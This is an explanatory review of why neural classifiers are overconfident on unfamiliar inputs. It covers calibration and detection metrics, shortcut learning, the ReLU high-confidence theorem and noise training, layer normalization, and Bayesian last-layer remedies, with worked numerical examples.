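# Feature collapse, overconfidence away from training data, and distance-aware uncertainty

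## What confidence, features and shortcuts are

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list and gives every class a probability. People often treat the largest probability as a measure of how much to trust the answer. This is often reasonable for inputs that resemble the training data, but it can fail badly for other inputs. Much of the research on uncertainty in deep learning is about why it fails and what could replace it.

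Suppose a classifier is trained only to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training photographs nearly always show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. It is then given an image of random pixels, a photograph of a boat on a lake, and a photograph of a sparrow (a landbird) in front of a lake. It labels all three "waterbird" with a probability near one.

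These are three different failures, and a method that fixes the first may not fix the third. The noise resembles nothing in the training set, yet the classifier still assigns a high probability. The boat belongs to neither class, but its background appeared with one of the two labels in training. The sparrow does have a correct label, but the classifier gets it wrong because the bird and the background suggest different labels.

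### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, z_1 to z_K, one for each class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, in the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, roughly as follows:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

The prediction is the class with the largest p_k, and "confidence" here means only that largest value.

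Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, even when the input belongs to neither. It also rises quickly with the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the problem to this fast-growing exponential, because a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a great deal, so unfamiliar inputs seldom produce an even spread. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, compared with the 10% that an even spread over the ten digits would have given.

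### The feature extractor and the output layer

A deep classifier divides naturally into two parts. All layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), its features. The output layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The output layer receives only the feature vector h(x). If a boat and a duck have the same feature vector, they get the same logits and the same confidence, and replacing the output layer cannot separate them. This is the extreme case of feature collapse, the mapping of distinct inputs to nearly the same features. The output layer can also return a confidence near one for noise, even when the features place that noise far from every bird. Overconfidence can therefore come from either the features or the output layer, and fixing one does not fix the other.

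In this literature, "feature" can also mean a property of the picture itself, such as the shape of a beak or the presence of water. A single coordinate of h(x) need not match any such property, as long as the vector as a whole preserves it.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 from the bird classifier can have two causes. The photograph may be so blurred that experienced birdwatchers would split evenly over it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Or the photograph may show something on which the training data gave no guidance, which is epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

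*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives everyday examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler gets slightly different readings, and taking more readings does not make the ruler less noisy. A classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs will do poorly on cats, but more photographs of cats would help.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the features. Suppose two species look alike in grey photographs but differ in colour. The confusion between them is aleatoric for a model restricted to grey images, but a model given colour images could learn to resolve it.

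The model should clearly have high epistemic uncertainty about noise and boats. The right level is less clear for the sparrow on the lake, because the training set may contain thousands of landbirds and thousands of lakes but almost no landbirds on lakes.

### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any good

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard illustration, which Guo and colleagues use, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the departure from that ideal. One sorts n predictions into M bins by their confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, conf(B_m), with the share of correct answers, acc(B_m). The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

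ECE = sum over bins of (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose half the predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other half in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.60. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. They also warn that a classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong once the data shift. Because ECE is computed over a whole set of predictions, it doesn't show whether any single prediction is reliable.

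The boat calls for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector computes a score for each input and accepts those above a threshold as familiar. Confidence can serve as the score. Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector because, if nearly all inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts everything has high accuracy.

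AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the confidences are badly wrong. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise test, using confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 90% even though the model assigned the noise 91% confidence on average, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

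FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, does fix a threshold, chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply. A detector that ranks 90% of OOD inputs below all familiar inputs and the other 10% above them has an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 10%. A detector that ranks 90% of familiar inputs above all OOD inputs and the other 10% below them also has an AUROC of 90%, but its FPR95 is 100%, because it has to accept every OOD input in order to accept 95% of familiar ones.

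### A Gaussian process with one training point

Unlike the softmax formula, a Gaussian process (GP) explicitly accounts for where the training data lie. A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. These variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function at different inputs x.

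A second function, the kernel, fixes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance r between the inputs:

k(x, x') = exp(−r² / 2)

The kernel value of two inputs is 1 when they are at the same place and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The function therefore has variance 1 everywhere before any observation, and we assume its mean is 0.

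Now suppose someone observes the function at a single training point x_1, without noise. For any set X of training points, the variance that remains at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between the training points. With one point this matrix is just the number 1, and both of the other factors in the subtracted term equal exp(−r² / 2). What remains is

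variance = 1 − exp(−r²)

The variance is 0 at the training point, where r = 0. It rises to 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2, which is almost the variance before the observation. The predicted mean is the observed value times exp(−r² / 2), so it falls to 61% of that value at r = 1 and 14% at r = 2. Far from the data, the mean and variance of a GP with this kernel return to what they were before any observations.

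The variance depends only on positions, not on the observed value. A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty rises in this way with distance from the training data, under some chosen metric.

The GP's variance depends on the choice of metric. Dividing all distances by a length scale of 4 turns r = 2 into 0.5 and cuts the variance from 0.98 to 0.22. The space in which r is measured matters more than the unit. If the GP takes feature vectors h(x) as its inputs instead of pixels, r is the distance between features. A boat whose features coincide with those of a training duck then has r = 0 and variance 0, even though the GP's arithmetic is correct.

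### Shortcut features and intended features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes, so it did no better than random guessing once position no longer predicted shape.

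Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules gave the same labels, so the training data could not single out the one the experimenters intended. A test set from the same source could not do so either, so high accuracy on one is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended rule. What a network learns also depends on its architecture. This network was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional design would have ruled out this particular shortcut.

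In their terms, shape is the intended feature, the property the labels are meant to track. Position is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training but is not what the label means. For the bird classifier, the intended feature is the kind of bird and the shortcut feature is the background.

The article by Geirhos and colleagues is the usual reference for the term "shortcut learning". It applied the term to several problems that researchers had been studying separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was following the facial expressions of the people who asked them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), builds on that account and distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations. A spurious correlation exists in the data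 when a property irrelevant to the task goes along with the label, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the intended feature and the bird would be the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues insist that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature.

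A network can learn to use the background instead of the bird in the same picture partly because a label gives the correct class but no reason for it. The survey also lists several tendencies that contribute. Training tends to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, and to favour the shortcut when the intended feature is noisier. A very large network can keep using the shortcut and memorise the few training pictures that contradict it.

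### The boat and the sparrow

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat an image as produced by features that depend on the label, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, and features that depend on the surroundings. A conventional OOD input, such as a cat indoors, matches the training data in neither group, while the boat on water matches only in its surroundings. They call the second kind "spurious OOD", and this report calls it a shortcut-only input. Geirhos and colleagues mention a real case in which a network might label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

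The sparrow in front of the lake is a decorrelated input. It contains both the shortcut feature and the intended feature, which agreed in training but now point to different labels. A cow on a beach is another example, for a classifier whose training images showed cows on grass.

| | Shortcut-only input | Decorrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Boat on water | Landbird on water |
| Shortcut feature | Present: water | Present: water |
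| Intended feature | Absent: no bird of either class | Present: a landbird |
| Correct label among the classes | None | "Landbird" |
| Desirable output | Rejection as unfamiliar | "Landbird", or at least high uncertainty |
| Natural measure | AUROC, FPR95 | Accuracy, and whether uncertainty rises |

Whether the sparrow counts as OOD depends on the definition. Ming and colleagues reserve the term for inputs whose label lies outside the training classes, so by their definition the sparrow is a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. If OOD means any input from a different source, a collection of landbirds photographed on lakes qualifies. But a detector built to find unfamiliar objects has none to find in such a picture, because the bird and the lake both appear in the training set and only their combination is new.

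## ReLU classifiers whose confidence rises without limit

In the bird example, a classifier gave an image of random pixels a probability near one. For a large family of networks, some overconfidence of this kind follows from the arithmetic of the layers, almost regardless of the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to one.

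The family consists of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which were the usual choice for image classifiers at the time. The proof relies only on these networks being piecewise affine with a finite number of pieces.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t). For a given input, if the total before ReLU is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

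Suppose we fix which units are on. Every layer then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, and a chain of such steps collapses into one step of the same kind. The vector of logits is

z(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row for each class. A function of this form is called affine. When the input moves far enough for some unit to switch on or off, V and a change. The input space thus divides into regions, each with its own V and a.

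A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of on and off, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Within a region, the sum at each unit is an affine function of the input, so requiring that unit to be on (or off) limits the region to one side of a flat boundary. The region is the set of points that meet all N of these requirements, which makes it convex.

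Convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling fit this description. So does batch normalization after training, because it then rescales by fixed stored numbers.

### The proof, along a ray from the origin

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor s, the point sx moves along a ray from the origin and eventually leaves any bounded training set. Each region is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and return. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of s all the points sx lie in a single region (Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues).

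Theorem 3.1 also assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then, for almost every x, the probability of one class at sx tends to 1 as s grows.

To see why, start at the point where the ray has entered its last region. From there on, V and a no longer change, and the logit of class k is

z_k(sx) = s (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of V. Each logit is now a straight line in s with slope v_k · x. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Two classes j and k can tie only if (v_j − v_k) · x = 0. Since the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of the space with no volume, and there are only finitely many such slices. This is what "almost every x" excludes.

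The gap between the winning logit and the logit of any other class j is

s (v_k* − v_j) · x + (a_k* − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to s and the second stays fixed, so the gap grows without limit. The confidence can be written as

1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ k* of exp(−gap_j))

and every exponential in the sum goes to zero, so the confidence goes to 1.

The smallest example has one input and two logits, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The rows of V are 1 and 0 for positive x, and 0 and −1 for negative x, so the condition holds in both regions. Suppose the training points lie at −1 and 1. Confidence is 0.73 at the training point x = 1 and rises away from the data, to 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10.

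The result can fail if rows are identical. If we replace the second logit with the constant 0, both rows are zero for negative x, and the confidence stays at 0.5 however far x goes in that direction. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network has identical rows in all the regions that stretch to infinity, and they know of no way to enforce this during training.

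Adjusting the outputs after training therefore does not help. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by a constant T. With T = 10, the toy network reaches 0.99995 at x = 100 instead of x = 10. Rejecting inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold also fails, because confidence at these inputs is high.

### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

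Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues contrast the ReLU network with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose logits are built from the same bell-shaped function of distance as the Gaussian process kernel:

z_k(x) = sum over training points x_l of c_kl × exp(−γ |x − x_l|²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. No exponential in the sum exceeds exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most C × exp(−γr²), where C is the largest value, over all pairs of classes j and k, of the sum of |c_jl − c_kl| over the training points. As r grows, the logits become equal and the softmax spreads its probability evenly. Theorem 3.2 gives the distance at which this happens. With K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

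r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(C / log(1 + Kε))

An example to compare with the toy network has one training point of each class, at 1 and −1, with γ = 1 and a coefficient of 10 for each point's own class and 0 for the other. The confidence is 0.99995 at x = 1, 0.975 at x = 2, 0.546 at x = 3 and 0.5003 at x = 4. The theorem guarantees that it is within 0.01 of 0.5 at any point more than 2.63 from the training data.

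However, this distance is measured between raw inputs, and two photographs of the same bird can be far apart pixel by pixel. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

### How far one has to go

The limit as s goes to infinity would matter little if confidence became high only at very large s. To measure the required factor, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest s, starting from 1, at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of four networks: a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits), and residual networks for SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes).

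The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. These are modest, but most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values exceeded the maximum brightness of 1.

The researchers then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the network. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to full brightness, so the images are nearly white with dark specks. They are valid inputs, and a camera fault could produce something like them. The theorem does not explain the high confidence on these images, because it applies to inputs scaled along a straight ray and clipping moves them off that ray.

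These figures describe networks from 2018, and the numbers for a current model could be quite different.

### Training on noise

Since no adjustment of the outputs could solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They picked a source of inputs that almost certainly belong to no class, namely noise images, and added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

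average of CE(x_i, y_i) + λ × average of L(Z)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Z is a noise image, and L(Z) is the logarithm of the largest class probability at Z. With ten classes, L(Z) ranges from log(0.1) ≈ −2.3, when the network spreads its probability evenly, to 0 at full confidence. This method is called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of every training batch was noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing values at random, then blurring the result to create some larger blotches.

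One worry is that the network learns to be unsure at these noise images but not right next to them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces L(Z) with the worst case in a neighbourhood:

maximum of L(u) over all u with |u − Z| ≤ 0.3 in every pixel value

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. ACET approximates it with 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises the confidence. For the test, the researchers used 200 steps. The results for the CIFAR-10 network were as follows.

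| Average confidence on | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst case near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA reduced confidence on noise to the lowest possible value, but the search still found high-confidence inputs near the noise. ACET removed nearly all of these too. Neither method increased test error, which was 8.87% for both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

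The last row, CIFAR-100, is more relevant to an input like the boat because it contains photographs of other kinds of objects. ACET barely changed the AUROC on these images, which went from 85.6% to 85.2%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a structure similar to the training images. A boat on a lake looks far more like a duck on a lake than like blurred noise, so noise training is unlikely to help much with it.

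A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, but remained 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The gain was clearer inside the valid range, where the share of clipped noise images above 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, though only to 50.2% for SVHN.

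*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) also criticized noise training for giving no guarantee far from the training data, and proposed CCU, a model whose predictions provably become close to uniform there. Other fixes model uncertainty in the network's weights or replace the output layer with one that tracks distance from the training data.

### Inputs with an upper limit and inputs without one

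The theorem relies on scaling an input up without limit, but pixel values here cannot exceed 1. If the brightest value in an image is already 0.9, the image can be multiplied by at most 1.11. So the theorem alone does not establish that any valid image gets high confidence, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

Many other inputs have no such limit. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 numbers that summarised the first 48 hours of measurements. The researchers then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and checked whether the models' uncertainty could separate the corrupted records from the originals. A device that reports in the wrong unit could cause a similar error in practice.

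For most models the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below 50%, meaning the models tended to be more confident about the corrupted patients than about the real ones. The four exceptions were two models that directly estimate how typical an input is, a special kind of ensemble, and a network with uncertain weights, which was also much worse at predicting deaths.

Theorem 3.1 does not quite cover this experiment because it scales all the inputs together, but it is easy to extend. If every feature except one stays fixed, the fixed features contribute a constant to the first layer, which can be added to that layer's biases. The result is a ReLU network of the single growing feature. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a result for this case under a somewhat stronger condition on V, that it has no zero entries. It also shows that several other uncertainty scores, including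 ones that average over many networks, settle at a fixed level as the feature grows, because the probabilities they are computed from stop changing.

The growing input can also be time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses the same step to show that an ordinary ReLU network becomes overconfident as it forecasts further ahead. The result concerns the limit of infinite time, but in the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years of the last time points supplied, so the limit can be relevant at ordinary forecasting distances.

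The evidence from newer image classifiers is more encouraging. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black, plain grey and various patterns. The paper reports the FPR95 of softmax confidence on seven of these sets. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, the FPR95 never exceeded 0.5%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without that pretraining, did equally well on most of the sets but accepted 60.5% of the images with one pattern.

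So classifiers can still be highly confident on crude artificial images, but they no longer always are. Replacing confidence with a distance between feature vectors did not solve the problem. On the same ConvNeXt, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average for each class, accepted every plain black, white and grey image.

### What normalization changes

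Many current networks, especially transformers, rescale the features just before the output layer. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the feature vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on the input, so the network is not piecewise affine and Theorem 3.1 does not apply.

Suppose the toy network takes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as features, normalizes them, and uses the results as logits. For any positive x the features are x and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both x/2, so the normalized features are 1 and −1. The gap between the logits is then 2, and the confidence is 0.88 whether x is 1, 10 or 1,000,000. If the output layer multiplies the normalized features by 5, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995 at all three points. Normalization caps the confidence but doesn't make it fall with distance.

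Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give the general bound. After layer normalization, a vector of d features has length at most

(largest learned scale) × √d + (length of the learned shift)

and any continuous output computed from it is therefore bounded. The bound can be very loose for a classifier. With 768 features, a learned scale of 1 and no shift, the length can reach 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1 and their constants are equal, the gap between the two logits can also reach 27.7. That allows a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹², which is no protection in practice.

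The position of the normalization also matters. In a transformer, each block normalizes its own input and adds its output to a running total. A very large input can pass through this total unchanged despite the normalization inside the blocks, so the result is bounded only if the total itself is normalized at the end.

Bounded outputs can still be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples, with all coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the squared error was about 0.00001. It rose to 27 when they tested the models with coefficients drawn from between −10 and 10, partly because the predictions levelled off at fixed values. Retraining without the final normalization removed this limit on the predictions, but the error still grew sharply.

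In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to expected outputs that grow without limit. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set. This does not contradict the result on transformers, because the main theorem concerns fully connected networks, which have no residual connections to carry the input around the normalization.

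The bound also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some of the weight settings with the lowest training loss still give unbounded outputs despite the normalization. In practice, though, the normalization seems to help. They trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variance on the large proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. Both kinds of network did almost equally well on small proteins.

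Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function changes much less. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, studied GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers. They fitted a network of 64 GELU units to the function x² between −3 and 3. Its output grew in both directions, to about 1,200 at x = −200 and 1,100 at x = 200, even though a single GELU unit flattens out in one direction. This happens because units with positive input weights keep growing on the right, and units with negative ones keep growing on the left. Of 15 networks they trained, 14 behaved this way. In the other, every input weight was positive, and the output went flat on the left, much like the toy network with a constant second logit. A GELU classifier without a final normalization should therefore have roughly the same problem as a ReLU classifier.

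### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Networks often become less confident on the less extreme unfamiliar inputs that people more often test. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks trained with three loss functions on eight datasets, mostly of images and one of text. As the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant.

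The constant was close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the least confident prediction possible.

The comparison on the text dataset, which consists of product reviews, is weaker than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Misclassified inputs tend to get lower confidence anyway, so this selection may have produced part of the drift. The pattern in the image datasets does not depend on it.

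Their explanation has two parts. First, unfamiliar inputs produce smaller feature vectors in the later layers. Training tunes each layer's weights to a few directions in which the training features vary, and the features of unfamiliar inputs align less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Second, when little signal arrives, the constants added at each layer determine the output, and these constants encode something close to the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found the same trends with batch normalization, layer normalization and neither. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) reports the same steady shrinking of features in graph neural networks.

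Kang and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because it compares different inputs of similar size, while the theorem follows a single input as it is scaled up. The drift also appears in Hein and colleagues' table, where the normally trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 74% to 83% confidence on noise and unfamiliar photographs, compared with 95% on its own test images. Those averages are still far above the 10% that equal probabilities for the ten classes would give. The theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' work also restricts inputs to length at most 1 and mostly considers ReLU networks without bias terms. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every logit, so an unfamiliar input may well produce small logits at its normal size and very large ones after scaling by 1,000.

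Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two differently. They point out that softmax probabilities cannot diverge, and they restrict the claim of divergence to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalization. This seems too restrictive for confidence, because the logits behind the probabilities can still diverge, and that divergence drives the confidence to 1.

Whether drifting towards a constant prediction is safe depends on the constant. About 13% of patients in the intensive-care data died, so a network that fell back on the class shares would predict survival with 87% confidence for a patient unlike any in its training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar collapse for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions on new tables of data. Under its assumptions, predictions at far-away inputs converge to one fixed distribution, which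 also need not give the classes equal probability.

The designer can also choose the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so declining is the best constant choice. As they added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards their averages and the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier, which has no option to decline, kept answering. Rather than relying on this tendency, *TrustMix* (2026) modifies the output of a trained network so that it converges to a distribution the user specifies far from the training data. The method still needs a good measure of distance from that data.

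The tendency has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, which pushed the predictions away from the constant. Adding specks of noise to photographs of faces had a similar effect on a network that estimated people's ages, although the noise wasn't designed to fool it. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant, but the noise moved them away and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces were unfamiliar but contained plenty of the texture that the network associated with age.

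## Adding uncertainty about the weights of a ReLU network

The overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to a network with one fixed set of weights. But other weights would often fit a finite training set about as well. A Bayesian neural network therefore uses a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that adding uncertainty about the weights reduces overconfidence far from the data. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution, the confidence of a two-class ReLU network tends to a limit below one as the input moves outward along any ray. This holds even if only the output layer's weights are treated as uncertain.

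### The softened logit

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on f, the first class's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first class is sigmoid(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), and the confidence is sigmoid(|f|). The output layer computes f as w · h(x), where h(x) is the feature vector.

Now let w have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For any given input, f is then Gaussian too, with

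mean m = μ · h(x) and variance v = h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x)

The prediction is the average of sigmoid(f) over this Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, but replacing the sigmoid with Φ(√(π/8) f) gives a good approximation, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Both curves are S-shaped and have the same slope at zero.

Unlike the sigmoid, Φ has an exact average. It is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable e falls below √(π/8) f, or in other words that e − √(π/8) f is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −√(π/8) m and variance 1 + (π/8) v, so the probability is Φ(√(π/8) m / √(1 + (π/8) v)). Replacing Φ by the sigmoid again gives

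average probability ≈ sigmoid(z), where z = m / √(1 + (π/8) v)

The number z is a scaled-down logit. It equals m when v = 0, and as v grows it shrinks towards 0, which moves the probability towards 0.5. Temperature scaling also divides the logits, but it uses the same constant for every input, whereas here the divisor grows with the variance at each input.

### Why the confidence levels off

Along a ray sx, a ReLU network eventually stays in one region, where its features have the form h(sx) = sUx + c for a fixed matrix U and vector c. The mean m then grows in proportion to s. The variance v contains the features twice, so it grows like s², and its square root grows like s. The factor s therefore cancels from z:

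|z(sx)| → |μ · Ux| / √((π/8) (Ux)ᵀ Σ (Ux))

Theorem 2.4 turns this into a bound that holds in every direction. The numerator is at most |μ| |Ux|. The denominator is at least √((π/8) λ_min) |Ux|, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. The length |Ux| cancels, which leaves

limit of the confidence ≤ sigmoid(|μ| / √((π/8) λ_min))

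The simplest case has a single feature whose weight has mean 2.

| Feature value | Weight fixed at 2 | Weight variance 1 | Weight variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The limit is below one because the drawn weights don't all lead to the same class. Each weight drawn from the Gaussian gives an ordinary ReLU network, whose confidence goes to one far from the training data. But with mean 2 and variance 1, only about 97.7% of the drawn weights are positive. The other 2.3% are negative and give networks whose confidence in the other class goes to one. The exact average therefore tends to 0.977. The formula gives 0.96 because the sigmoid and Φ differ somewhat in their tails.

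In this example the confidence rises with distance until it reaches its limit, and it stays there. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that whenever the feature extractor has no bias terms, the confidence approaches its limit from below once the input is far enough out.

The bound can also be very high. With |μ| = 10 and λ_min = 0.01, it is sigmoid(160), which differs from one only around the 70th decimal place. The true limit may be lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

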